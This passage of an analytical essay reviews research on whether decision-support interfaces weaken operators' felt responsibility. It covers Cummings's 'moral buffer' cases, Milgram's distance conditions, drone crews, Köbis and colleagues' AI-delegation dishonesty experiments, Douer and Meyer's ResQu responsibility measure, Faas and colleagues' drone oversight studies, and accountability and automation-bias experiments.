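There is also little sign that a screen made the captain feel detached. The inquiry found that having two other ships under his control intensified his feeling of responsibility, and it took his delay in firing as evidence that he understood how serious the consequences would be. The military was judging one of its own, and Cox reports that some fellow officers thought the captain's aggressiveness had created the danger, but aggressiveness is not moral distance either. Cummings uses the case to introduce her subject and says that questions of responsibility underlie the usability problem, but she does not show that a moral buffer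 contributed to the shooting. Nor does she show that one contributed to the deaths in another of her examples, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine. Its technicians in the 1980s did not know they were giving lethal doses, so they could not have been distancing themselves from the harm.

### The APACHE score and the cartoon dog

Two other cases are closer to what Cummings means by a buffer. The Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation, or APACHE, is a scoring system that predicts outcomes for severely ill patients. Hospitals can use it to help judge whether further treatment would be futile. Its designers recommend that doctors use it only as a consultation tool when deciding whether to withdraw life support.

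Cummings describes how staff could go from consulting the score to letting it decide. The score is right in case after case, and overworked staff come to rely on it. Following it becomes a rule of thumb and eventually the default, though neither the software nor the official procedure has changed. A doctor could then say that the computer, not she, had turned off the life support.

This drift would be dangerous even if the score were accurate, because APACHE predicts better for groups than for individuals. Suppose it gives each of a hundred patients a 5% chance of survival, and exactly five would live if treatment continued. The doctor cannot identify those five from the score, so if she follows it automatically and stops treatment for everyone, they will die along with the rest.

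But Cummings made up the doctor's excuse as an illustration and names no hospital where the drift took place. The case shows how a moral buffer could form, but not how often one does. Doctors can also rely heavily on a score for good reasons, such as correcting their own optimism, and still regard the decision as theirs.

A military mission-planning tool used a cartoon dog as its help feature. Cummings finds this curious because the planners were responsible for weapons worth millions of dollars and were planning "certain death". She thinks such a cheerful picture could add to their detachment. She considers whether it might relieve stress, but argues that making the task seem fun is the wrong way to do that.

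Researchers could fairly easily test whether the dog matters by giving planners the same scenarios with either the dog or a plain help menu, then comparing how long they deliberated and how many civilian deaths they accepted. Cummings reports no such comparison, and a cartoon in a help menu seems unlikely to change much by itself. Her objection may still be right as a matter of respect for the people the missiles would kill, but then it does not depend on the planners' psychology.

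### Her advice to designers

Cummings accepts full automation for rigid tasks where failure is unlikely. She considers it too brittle for circumstances that keep changing, and there she recommends keeping operators engaged in the decision, even if this gives them more work and makes the system less efficient.

She also recommends involving as few people as possible in each decision, so that nobody can assume someone else is taking care of it. She expects accountability to come mainly from an organisation's structure and policies, but suggests that designers can control the number of people involved. Finally, she advises designers to be wary of anything that makes a lethal system resemble a video game, especially if it requires very quick decisions.

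The *Vincennes* inquiry does not fit well with some of this advice. The captain was fully engaged, and the gunboat battle left him almost no time to verify what his crew told him about the aircraft. One of the commanders who reviewed the findings also thought that putting an inexperienced officer in charge of coordinating air defence had removed a "double check" on the information. Involving more people in a decision can dilute responsibility, as Cummings fears, but it can also make it more likely that someone notices a mistake.

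### Distance from the victim

Cummings's best-known evidence on distance comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s. An experimenter told each participant to give another person, the "learner", increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Cummings reports that 70% of participants refused when the learner was in sight, while 35% refused when he was in a remote location.

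The 70% figure comes from a different condition. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) collected the results of all of Milgram's variations, and the table shows those most directly relevant to interfaces. Each of these had 40 participants.

| Condition | Continued to the maximum shock | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Learner in another room, does not cry out | 26 | 35% |
| Learner in another room, cries out | 25 | 37.5% |
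| Learner in the same room | 16 | 60% |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 | 70% |
| Learner in another room, experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 | 62.5% |
| Participant reads out the questions while someone else gives the shocks | 37 | 7.5% |

Refusals rose to 70% only when participants had to hold the learner's hand to the plate. When he was just in the same room, 60% refused, which reduces the gap that Cummings attributes to sight from 35 points to 25. Being in the same room as the learner also involves more than seeing him. Hearing him cry out from next door made almost no difference to refusals, which suggests that adding a little information about the victim to a screen might not restore much concern.

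One of the last two rows counts against Cummings's argument, and the other supports it. Most people defied recorded instructions, the closest thing in these experiments to a recommendation from a machine. The physical presence of an authority seems to have mattered, and a computer has no equivalent. But nearly everyone continued when someone else gave the shocks. Their position resembles that of an operator who approves a strike that a machine then carries out, so this result supports Cummings better than the figures she quotes.

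The comparison has limits. Haslam and colleagues note that archival research has found "troubling discrepancies" between how Milgram described his methods and what took place. His participants were also under orders, whereas Cummings stresses that the users of weapon interfaces will be decision makers with their own authority.

Her other source is Dave Grossman, a military historian and psychologist who argues that people become less resistant to killing as their distance from the victim grows. In his account, soldiers in hand-to-hand combat have often refused to kill, while crews firing from far away almost never have. The graph Cummings reproduces has no numbers, only a scale from "low" to "high" resistance. Even if the pattern is real, distance may not be the cause, because a bomber crew also differs from an infantryman in training, supervision and personal danger.

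Grossman's wider case for a natural resistance to killing relies on S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian who claimed that no more than about a quarter of American infantrymen fired their weapons in combat during the Second World War. The historian Roger Spiller argued in 1988 that Marshall had probably never collected the data to support this. Distance may still matter, but neither Milgram nor Grossman tested the effect of a computer interface.

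Drone crews come closer to a test of simple distancing, because they work at screens, often thousands of miles from the people they watch and sometimes kill. Many are troubled by the work, although simple distancing predicts that they should largely not be. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators in 2014 and found symptoms consistent with post-traumatic stress disorder in 4.3%. That is lower than the usual estimates for troops returning from deployment, but hard to explain if a screen shields people from what they do. In a 2013 comparison of medical records, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber found no significant difference in mental-health diagnoses between pilots of drones and of crewed aircraft, after adjusting for factors such as age and previous deployments.

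The likely reason is that a drone's cameras reduce the crew's emotional distance from the target. A crew may watch the same man for days, see him with his family, and then watch the aftermath of the strike, whereas the planner of a Tomahawk attack works from a map. People can therefore be emotionally close to a target who is physically far away, and what the screen shows may matter more than the number of miles.

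This evidence counts against the assumption that working through a screen is enough to numb people. It does not refute Cummings, because people can be detached when they make a decision and distressed afterwards. Some of the distress may also come from long shifts, or from moving between combat and family life every day.

### The computer as agent, authority and colleague

Cummings supports her claim that people treat computers as responsible agents with interviews that Batya Friedman and Lynette Millett conducted with 29 male computer science students. She overstates the result when she reports that these students held computers "at least partially responsible" for errors. In Friedman's 1995 account of 29 such interviews, 83% of the students attributed some form of decision-making or intention to computers, but only 21% consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. The students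 were also discussing computers in an interview and had no decision of their own to answer for.

Cummings adds that airline pilots ask "What is it doing?" and "Why did it do that?" about their automation. The automation researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods found that pilots ask these questions when a system has a lot of authority and gives little feedback. But someone can ask what a washing machine is doing without thinking that it could be morally responsible. The pilots' questions are better evidence that they were confused than that they had handed over responsibility. If so, the remedy is a display that explains what the system is doing.

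Cummings bases the claim about authority partly on how often people follow wrong recommendations. Cummings writes that 39 of the 40 people with an aid in Skitka's flight tasks "almost always" followed its wrong directives, but this overstates the rate, which averaged about four in six. People may also have followed the directives because they had stopped checking, without believing that the aid had any right to command them.

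Cummings cites research on "social loafing", the tendency of people to make less effort on a shared task than they would alone. She acknowledges that its effect on moral responsibility is less well understood, and that treating the computer as another member of the group is her own conjecture. The conjecture is plausible, but a person who works less hard in a group can still feel just as guilty about the result.

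### How people instruct a machine to cheat

The best evidence that an interface can change moral conduct came nearly two decades after Cummings's paper. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants privately saw the results of ten die rolls and were paid for the numbers reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six, so they could earn more by cheating. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the others had a machine report for them, using one of three interfaces.

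| How the rolls were reported | Participants who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| The participant reported each roll | 95% |
| The participant told the machine which number to report for each result | About 75% |
| The participant chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| The participant set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to these conditions. They then repeated the experiment with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who delegated were very similar. A dial with seven settings may make it easier to be slightly dishonest than a list of exact instructions does, but the findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers themselves.

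With the dial, people could profit from cheating without explicitly asking for it. Köbis and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a vague instruction lowers the moral cost of cheating, which is the discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest. This is very close to a moral buffer. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, describes AI as creating "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions".

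Other results from the same project narrow the claim. In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions were requests to cheat, and there was no clear evidence that people made more of these requests to the machine. Dishonesty in the earlier experiments may therefore have increased because the controls were vague, with the machine itself contributing little. When delegation was optional, about half of the participants chose it whichever interface they had, even though some interfaces offered better cover for cheating.

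These participants told a machine what to do, whereas a doctor or an officer using decision support receives a recommendation and decides whether to accept it. Only a few cents were at stake, and nobody was hurt. The results are most relevant to systems that operators configure in advance. For example, a targeting program might let a commander move a slider from "cautious" to "aggressive", or it might require the commander to enter an acceptable number of civilian deaths. The program could behave identically in both cases, but the second design would make it much harder for the commander to avoid thinking about those deaths.

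### Cummings's later work

Cummings later studied self-driving cars and worked for a time at the US highway safety agency. Her focus shifted from the operator towards the people who build and regulate the system. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she recalls pleading with a Senate committee in 2016 to regulate AI in vehicles, links the technology to at least 25 deaths in the United States since then, and calls the lack of technical understanding in industry and government "appalling". The first lesson in her slides in *Deploying AI* is that human errors in operation "get replaced with human errors in coding", and another is that maintaining an AI system matters as much as creating it.

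This develops the 2006 argument more than it reverses it, since Cummings had always said that designers have ethical duties. But it changes what an operator's excuse that "the computer did it" means. In the 2006 argument, the excuse was a sign that the operator had lost sight of their own responsibility. If human error has moved into the code, the excuse can be roughly correct, because a programmer or a manager made the error. The title of Cummings's *Identifying AI Hazards and Responsibility Gaps* (2025) includes the philosophers' term "responsibility gap", which means harm that nobody can fairly be held responsible for. That is a different problem from a person's failure to feel responsible.

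It also exposes an assumption in Cummings's original argument, that a weakened sense of responsibility is a kind of illusion that good design should prevent. This is true of a commander who chooses a target and then uses the interface to feel distant from the decision. But an operator who has ten seconds to veto a recommendation, and no means of checking it, may feel only slightly responsible because they had only slight influence on the outcome. An interface that made this operator feel fully responsible would give them a false impression of their influence.

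## How much of the outcome the operator determines, and how much the operator feels

Douer and Meyer designed the Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model to estimate an operator's causal share in an outcome as a value between 0 and 1. They have since compared that value with how much operators and onlookers believe the operator contributed.

### Measuring the operator's share

The model relies on entropy, which measures how uncertain something is before one learns the answer. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, a foregone conclusion has an entropy of zero, and a biased coin falls in between. For results with probabilities *p*, the formula is

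*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

If *Y* is the system's recommendation and *Z* is the final action, the operator's share is

*H*(*Z* | *Y*) ÷ *H*(*Z*)

The denominator is the total uncertainty about the action, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows what the system recommended. The share is 0 if the recommendation settles the action and 1 if knowing the recommendation doesn't help predict the action. Douer and Meyer write the numerator as *H*(*Z*/*Y*), where the slash means "given", not division. In the full model, *Y* includes the recommendation and everything the system measured and inferred along the way. An equivalent formula in the paper on their first experiments contains a misprint, subtracting *H*(*X*), the entropy of the operator's choice, instead of *H*(*Y*).

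Suppose a program advises a welfare office to approve half of all claims and refuse the rest. A caseworker goes against 5% of its recommendations, equally often in each direction. Her decisions also split evenly, so there is one bit of uncertainty about what she will do with a claim. Someone who has seen the recommendation can predict her decision correctly 95% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is

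−(0.05 × log₂ 0.05) − (0.95 × log₂ 0.95) ≈ 0.29 bits

Dividing by one bit gives a causal share of 0.29. The table shows the same calculation for other rates.

| Recommendations the caseworker goes against | Her causal share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 100% | 0 |

The operator changed 5% of the decisions, but her rejections account for a 0.29 share of the uncertainty because nobody could tell from the recommendations which decisions she would change.

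### Why a better system leaves the operator a smaller share

The caseworker's share can fall even if she works as carefully as before. If the program is wrong on 10% of claims, and she catches half of its errors and never rejects a correct recommendation, she overrides 5% of its recommendations and her share is 0.29. If an update cuts the program's error rate to 2% and she still catches half of the errors, she overrides only 1% and her share drops to 0.08. Claimants are better off, because wrong decisions have fallen from 5% to 1%.

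Douer and Meyer prove a more general result for a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the system is. The better the system is at telling two kinds of case apart, the more weight such an operator gives its advice, and the easier it becomes to predict her actions from that advice. Their main example is a weapon that distinguishes targets from things that resemble them. When the system's ability to tell the two apart is more than double the operator's, her share in determining the outcome falls below 20%.

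In this example, an operator who must approve each attack determines the same share of the outcome as one who can only stop it. The model includes what the operator decides but not how long she has to decide, so it doesn't capture how the two arrangements differ when she is distracted or runs out of time.

### What the measure counts

The calculation requires stable conditions. If the caseworker rejects 20% of recommendations in her first month and 1% by the end of the year, no single figure describes her share. Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at different times to see whether the result stabilizes. To predict a share before anyone has used the system, a designer also needs to know how accurate the system and the operator are, and the relative weight each gives to different kinds of error.

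A more basic problem is that random rejections count as much as careful ones. A caseworker who rolled a twenty-sided die for each claim and went against the program on every 20 would also have a share of 0.29. Douer and Meyer's predictions avoid this problem by assuming a rational operator, but a share calculated from real behaviour does not. Douer and Meyer could fairly reply that the caseworker did determine those outcomes, however badly, because the share measures causation and not the quality of her decisions.

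The bottom row of the table is harder to defend. A caseworker who reverses every recommendation has a share of zero, because anyone who has seen the program's advice knows what she will decide, even though in the ordinary sense she has changed every decision. The measure also gives zero to someone who studies each claim, happens to agree with the program every time, and would have stopped a mistake if there had been one. It measures how unpredictable the operator is to someone who can see the system's output. That is often a reasonable guide to her influence, but it does not measure how ready she is to step in.

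An average also says little about one particular decision. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore propose two further measures for investigating a single event. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person's own observation. The other scores how reasonable the chosen action was, given everything the person knew at the time:

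reasonableness = *e*^(expected value of the chosen action) ÷ *e*^(expected value of the best action)

In one example, a system reports a signal, such as a product defect. The probability of a defect would be 72% based on the system's report alone and 1% based on the operator's observation alone. Combining the two properly gives 8%, with the operator supplying 79% of the information. If a correct decision is worth 10, a false alarm −10 and a missed defect −20, the expected value is 7.6 for rejecting the system's report and −8.4 for accepting it. Rejection therefore scores 1, the maximum. The item turns out to be defective, so an investigator who looked only at the result would have blamed the operator for a good decision.

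This second measure gives a low score to someone who rejects sound advice at random, but the score depends on the units in which the investigator states the payoffs. Douer and Meyer give an example in which two actions are almost equally good and the slightly worse one scores 78%. Multiplying every payoff by ten would not change which action was better, but it would cut that score to about 9%. An investigator would also have to establish what the operator could see and how much each kind of mistake mattered, and those facts are often in dispute.

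### What operators believe they contributed

To test the model, Douer and Meyer had 60 students play a factory inspector. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be taller, but the heights of defective and intact items overlapped. A red or green light showed how a system had classified the item. Every student used one system that classified 69% of items correctly and another that classified 87% correctly. For half of the students, the heights overlapped so much that their own ability matched the worse system's. The other half had an easier task, and their ability matched the better system's.

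After 100 items with each system, the students rated their own contribution from 1 to 7. The researchers calculated the measured shares from the last 50 items, by which point the students had learned the task.

| Student's ability | System | Share predicted for an ideal operator | Measured share | Student's own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
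| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The students' ratings closely followed the measured shares, so people apparently have a fair idea of how much they add to a system's work. However, the ratings depended more on how good the system seemed than on the measured share.

The second row shows why a large share can be undesirable. Students with low ability should have nearly always followed the accurate system, but they overestimated themselves and kept overruling it. This raised their causal share from the ideal 12% to 46% and made their results worse than if they had just copied the light.

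A second experiment, with 30 students, showed that how readily a system flags items matters as well as how accurate it is. Douer and Meyer set one system to catch almost every defect, which meant that it also flagged 65% of the sound items. It distinguished defective from sound items as well as the accurate system did, but its red light was much weaker evidence of a defect. The operator's predicted share rose from 12% to 73%, and the measured share from 43% to 85%. A designer who makes a system very cautious therefore leaves more of the sorting to the operator.

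The ratings in both experiments are only weak evidence about felt responsibility. Students were asked whether they had used the system's verdicts, had relied on them more than on their own judgment, and could have done as well without them. A doctor could say she had relied heavily on a program and still feel that a patient's death was her fault. Only one question used the word "responsible", and it was about whether a human remains responsible when using the system. Low-ability students gave this an average rating of 4.3 for the accurate system, although they rated their own contribution at 2.5. The questions are too different for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that people don't think contributing little removes responsibility.

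In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) asked about guilt in a version of the dictator game, in which people divide money with someone who has no say. Two decision makers chose jointly, and the second was either a person or a machine. The type of partner had no effect on perceived responsibility or guilt. This fits Cummings's conjecture that a computer can count as another member of a group, but it does not support the idea that sharing a decision with a machine weakens responsibility more than sharing it with a person does.

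### How onlookers judge the operator

Observers may judge an operator's contribution differently than the operator does. In what psychologists call the "fundamental attribution error", observers attribute someone's behaviour too much to character and too little to the situation. Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, tested for this error by repeating the factory task with 30 pairs of students. One student in each pair, the actor, did the inspecting while the other watched from behind. All of the actors had low ability, and they behaved much as before, with measured shares of 81% and 49%.

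| Average rating of the actor's contribution, from 1 to 7 | Less accurate system | Accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observers | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Observers rated the actor's contribution slightly lower than the actor did with the less accurate system and higher with the accurate one, so they made too little allowance for the quality of the system. Actors rated their own ability above that of the less accurate system, although the two were equal. Douer and Meyer warn that managers could hold operators responsible for failures when the operators were right to trust the system. That is plausible, but the experiment involved no serious failure, and the questions again concerned reliance over many items.

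*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2020) describes a more realistic case, a cheese factory in Israel where a sensor on each of 30 milk containers signals to the control room when the container is empty. The operator then presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and signals that a container is empty when it still has milk in it. Flushing that container ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. To check an alert, the operator has to leave the control room for 15 minutes and climb a ladder, and the production delay costs 750 shekels.

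Checking the alerts does not pay, because 99.975% of them are correct. Even when the operator suspects a false alert, the container is empty 99.775% of the time, and pressing the button costs an average of about 11 shekels in ruined milk. An ideal operator would therefore always obey the alert, so the operator's calculated share in determining the outcome is zero.

The researchers then asked five employees about a morning on which an operator acted on a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among them thought the action was mostly correct and that the operator who took it bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the chief financial officer held that operator fully responsible, and a production-line worker took a similar view.

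Five people in one factory cannot show how managers in general think. In the story, the supervisor had filled that container half an hour earlier, and was right that the operator could have called to ask. Douer and colleagues left this option out of their calculation, which included only pressing the button and climbing the ladder. A call that took less than 11 shekels' worth of time would have been worthwhile whenever the operator had doubts. The calculated share of zero therefore depends on which options the researchers listed.

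### Overseeing a drone with fewer options

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of how an interface affects how responsible operators feel. In this online experiment, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each watched ten 40-second flight videos, along with readings such as battery level, wind speed and distance to the nearest obstacle. Towards the end of each video, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as a broken camera or an approaching tree. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six actions appeared: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular place. Participants had seven seconds to choose one, and could also reject them all.

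The researchers randomly varied how many actions participants could select. One group could choose any of the six. For the other groups, a simulated AI system greyed out all but four, two or one. In the first nine rounds, exactly one action would save the drone, and the system never greyed it out. In the tenth round, every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience at least one crash. Participants then rated statements including "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

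Participants with one available action felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had been less able to understand or foresee it. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in felt responsibility. The experiment was large enough to detect medium-sized differences between groups but could have missed small ones.

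Accuracy followed the same pattern. In the first nine rounds, participants with one action chose correctly more often, and faster, than the other three groups, which did not differ significantly from one another. This advantage was almost guaranteed, because the only available action was always right and participants could fail only by rejecting it or running out of time.

*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same experiment, slightly qualifies this result with a more detailed analysis. Participants with six actions were about 15 percentage points less accurate than those with two in the first round and about 20 points less accurate in the fifth, but the gap had almost disappeared by the ninth. Removing some options may therefore have helped people while they were still learning.

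The earlier report also found that participants with one action felt less autonomous and saw the work as less meaningful, and that both gaps grew as the experiment went on. Among those who had a choice, people who felt more autonomous were also more accurate. Feeling autonomous may have helped them concentrate, but having just saved several drones may also have made them feel more in control.

Faas and colleagues see a conflict between safety and responsibility in these results. Restricting people to the correct action prevented crashes, but it also removed the sense of responsibility that was one reason to have a person there. They suggest that designers can remove bad options as long as a meaningful decision remains, but they detected better performance only when no such decision was left.

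The conflict may be less severe outside the experiment because of how the researchers chose which actions to remove. In the groups with two and four actions, they kept the correct action and the wrong ones that people had chosen most often in an earlier study. The system therefore removed mistakes that few people would have made and left the common ones. A real system that greyed out a popular but dangerous action might prevent many crashes and still leave the operator several sensible options. A real system would also sometimes remove the right action, leaving the operator unable to correct the error.

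### Choices that are only apparent

Participants with one action judged accurately when they gave lower ratings, although those ratings look like the effect of a moral buffer. The system had chosen for them, and they could not have saved the drone. The higher ratings in the other groups are harder to justify, because those participants could not have saved it in the tenth round either. They may well have believed that another action would have worked, since some of the actions looked plausible and the feedback covered only the one they had chosen.

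Faas and colleagues conclude that participants felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. But the crash they rated happened in a round where nobody had such a choice, so the result is at least as consistent with people feeling responsible when they appear to have a choice.

Another possible explanation is that the final rating partly reflects earlier rounds, in which participants with several actions had often crashed drones through their own mistakes, while those with one action had crashed very few. Asking participants about responsibility after every crash, and telling some of them that no action could have worked, would help to separate these explanations. Ratings in a simulation where nobody could get hurt may also differ from what a real overseer would feel.

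If the appearance of choice is enough, a designer could make operators feel responsible without giving them any influence. The simplest way would be to add a second option that no sensible person would choose. Faas and colleagues call such options pseudo-choices and argue that oversight based on them is neither effective nor a fair basis for holding someone responsible. Participants seem to have recognised the most obvious pseudo-choice, which was to reject every action. This option was always available but could not save the drone, and they chose it only 50 times in more than 2,700 decisions.

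A choice is meaningful only if at least one option leads to a better result than the others and the operator has enough information and time to identify it. Counting the buttons on an interface does not show whether these conditions are met. Douer and Meyer argue that people contribute significantly only when they add something the system lacks, such as evidence of their own. Otherwise, they warn, an organisation may employ a person just to satisfy a rule.

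The cheese factory could give its operator that kind of evidence. A full container lasts about four hours, so an "empty" alert half an hour after a refill is probably false. If the screen showed the time of the last refill next to each alert, the operator could identify many false alerts without climbing a ladder. He would still overrule only about one alert in 4,000, and his average causal share would stay close to zero, but about once a month his decision could save a container of milk.

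## Whether accountability, training or a second person reduces deference

Showing the time of the last refill on the screen would help the factory's operator only if he looked at it and thought about it. Telling operators in advance that they will have to justify their decisions to someone may encourage this. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied the effects of such accountability since the early 1980s, and Linda Skitka worked with him on the subject before she turned to automation.

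### When having to justify a decision helps

Tetlock assumes that people avoid mental effort when they can. If they know what their listener thinks, the easiest way to prepare a justification is to adopt the listener's opinion. If they don't know, they have to imagine the objections various critics might raise, so they look for weaknesses in their own view before committing to it.

It also matters when people learn that they will be held accountable. In a 1983 experiment, Tetlock gave people evidence for and against a criminal defendant and varied the order. People who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Those who knew beforehand that they would have to justify it did not, but those who found out only after reading the evidence still did. Many decision-support systems show their recommendation before the operator has looked at anything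 else, so accountability that weakens first impressions might also weaken automation bias.

In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. To benefit, people must expect to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know. They must also feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

Workplaces often fail to meet these conditions, because employees usually know what their managers think of a system the organisation has just bought. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about an advertisement, with professionals from several agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, even if it was not the most accurate. A radiologist who answers to someone enthusiastic about the scan software might therefore accept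 more of its boxes than she would if she answered to nobody.

Thinking harder does not always improve judgment. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked people to make predictions from useful information, sometimes mixed with irrelevant details. The irrelevant details made predictions less extreme, especially among people who were held accountable. An accountable operator might likewise give some weight to a worthless recommendation just because it is there.

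### Answering for the result or for the method

A hospital could hold a radiologist to account for how many of her diagnoses are right, or for how she examines the scans. Psychologists call the first outcome accountability and the second process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments that mostly favour process accountability. Process accountability made people search for information more thoroughly, judge probabilities more accurately and become less likely to keep investing in a failing project. One explanation is that a demand for correct answers adds stress without helping people find them. People who answer for their method know that a sound procedure will protect them even if they are unlucky.

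Patil and colleagues doubt that these results apply to real organisations. In most of the experiments, participants did not know what their evaluators considered a good procedure, so they had to prepare for a wide range of questions. Employees usually do know, so if a hospital's checklist includes "review the AI findings", a radiologist can comply by clicking through every box.

The experimenters may also have shown more respect to people held accountable for their method. Those participants usually expected a conversation about their thinking, while many held accountable for results expected only a score or a bonus. Patil and colleagues think even small changes in wording could matter, such as replacing "we ask that you explain" with "you will be required to explain".

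Outcome accountability is easier to manipulate than process accountability. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter about intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers give the example of managers at H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. The managers produced steady growth by changing the dates of shipments and paying early for services, which cost the company money. An operator judged on their success rate could similarly pass the hardest cases to a colleague. But Tetlock and Mellers warn that process accountability can become a ritual in which people put their effort into looking rigorous.

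Pressure can also change which errors people make without making them better at telling cases apart. Suppose a hospital investigates every missed tumour but no unnecessary biopsies. Its radiologists can protect themselves by accepting more of the software's boxes, including doubtful ones. They will miss fewer tumours but make more errors of commission, so more healthy patients will have biopsies.

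### Students who had to justify their performance

In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick directly tested whether accountability affects automation bias. Students performed simulated flight tasks like those described earlier, with a similarly imperfect aid. Four groups expected to have to justify their performance, each on a different measure: overall, response accuracy, response speed, or how well they tracked the moving target with the joystick. A fifth group did not expect to justify anything.

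Students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or accuracy, but not when they were held accountable for speed or tracking.

This pattern makes sense given what each group had to justify. The gauges were always right and the aid was not, so the only way to be accurate was to keep looking at the gauges. Someone who does this will notice both events the aid fails to flag and directives that are wrong, which prevents both kinds of error. A student who has to justify slow responses has a reason to obey the aid at once, and one who has to justify poor tracking has a reason to rely on the aid to monitor the gauges. In the earlier calculation of when checking is worthwhile, accountability for accuracy makes the operator bear more of the consequences of an error.

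Although accuracy is an outcome, this result does not necessarily conflict with the research favouring accountability for the process, because anyone who read the gauges properly in this task would get the right answer. By contrast, a radiologist can study a scan carefully and still be wrong. If she is accountable only for her results, she will sometimes be blamed for bad luck and sometimes credited for a careless guess that happens to be right.

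### Pilots who felt accountable

In a parallel experiment, published by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues in 1998, airline pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

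The second finding is only a correlation, because the researchers could randomly assign the instructions pilots received but not how accountable they felt. Conscientiousness may lead pilots both to feel accountable and to check the instruments, in which case making a careless pilot feel more accountable might change nothing. Checking could also affect the feeling pilots report, since a pilot who has just spent a flight checking everything has good grounds to say afterwards that he felt accountable. The researchers also made this comparison only after the planned one had failed, which increases the risk that the pattern arose by chance.

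Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, had earlier summarised the pilot study and an experiment on students. For both studies, they reported results for participants who perceived themselves as accountable, but did not report the effect of the instructions.

The instruction may have failed with professional pilots because they already answer to an airline, a regulator and their passengers, so an interview with a researcher adds little accountability. Students in a laboratory normally answer to nobody, so the same instruction could affect them much more.

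When the pilots described how they had reached a decision, they also tended to recall instrument readings that matched the automation's message but that the simulator had never shown. This is a problem for any scheme that asks operators afterwards how they decided, because a pilot can sincerely report having checked a warning against the instruments and confirmed it when the instruments showed nothing that could confirm it.

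### A second person, a prompt and three kinds of training

Skitka's report to NASA describes an experiment on other remedies. She recruited 144 students; 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. One member of each pair, the pilot, used the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The experimenter told both that they were responsible for monitoring.

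Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every directive from the aid. Each student also received one of three kinds of training. As in the earlier experiment, the aid failed to flag six events and gave six wrong directives.

| What the training told students | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's directives | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid's directives | 3.31 |
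| They must check, because people tend to make errors of omission and commission with such aids | 2.59 |

Only the training about the errors made a significant difference. It also told students to check, so the improvement over the second group presumably came from explaining what goes wrong and how to prevent it. Students who received this training still followed 43% of the wrong directives.

None of the remedies significantly reduced errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six. A likely reason is that a wrong directive can remind people of their training, but nothing reminds them when the aid fails to flag an event. To catch the event, they have to be watching the gauges while nothing seems to be happening.

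The evidence that a plain instruction to check does not work is weaker than it looks. Students who received it followed, on average, about half a directive fewer than those who learned only that they could check. With 32 individuals or pairs in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance, but the experiment could also have missed a real benefit of that size. The prompt's failure is easier to understand because it accompanied every directive, right or wrong, so it didn't help students decide which ones to doubt.

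In the published version of the study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that pairs did no better than individuals on either kind of error. If each person missed 31% of the unflagged events (1.85 out of six) and their lapses were unrelated, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, so pairs would catch far more than individuals.

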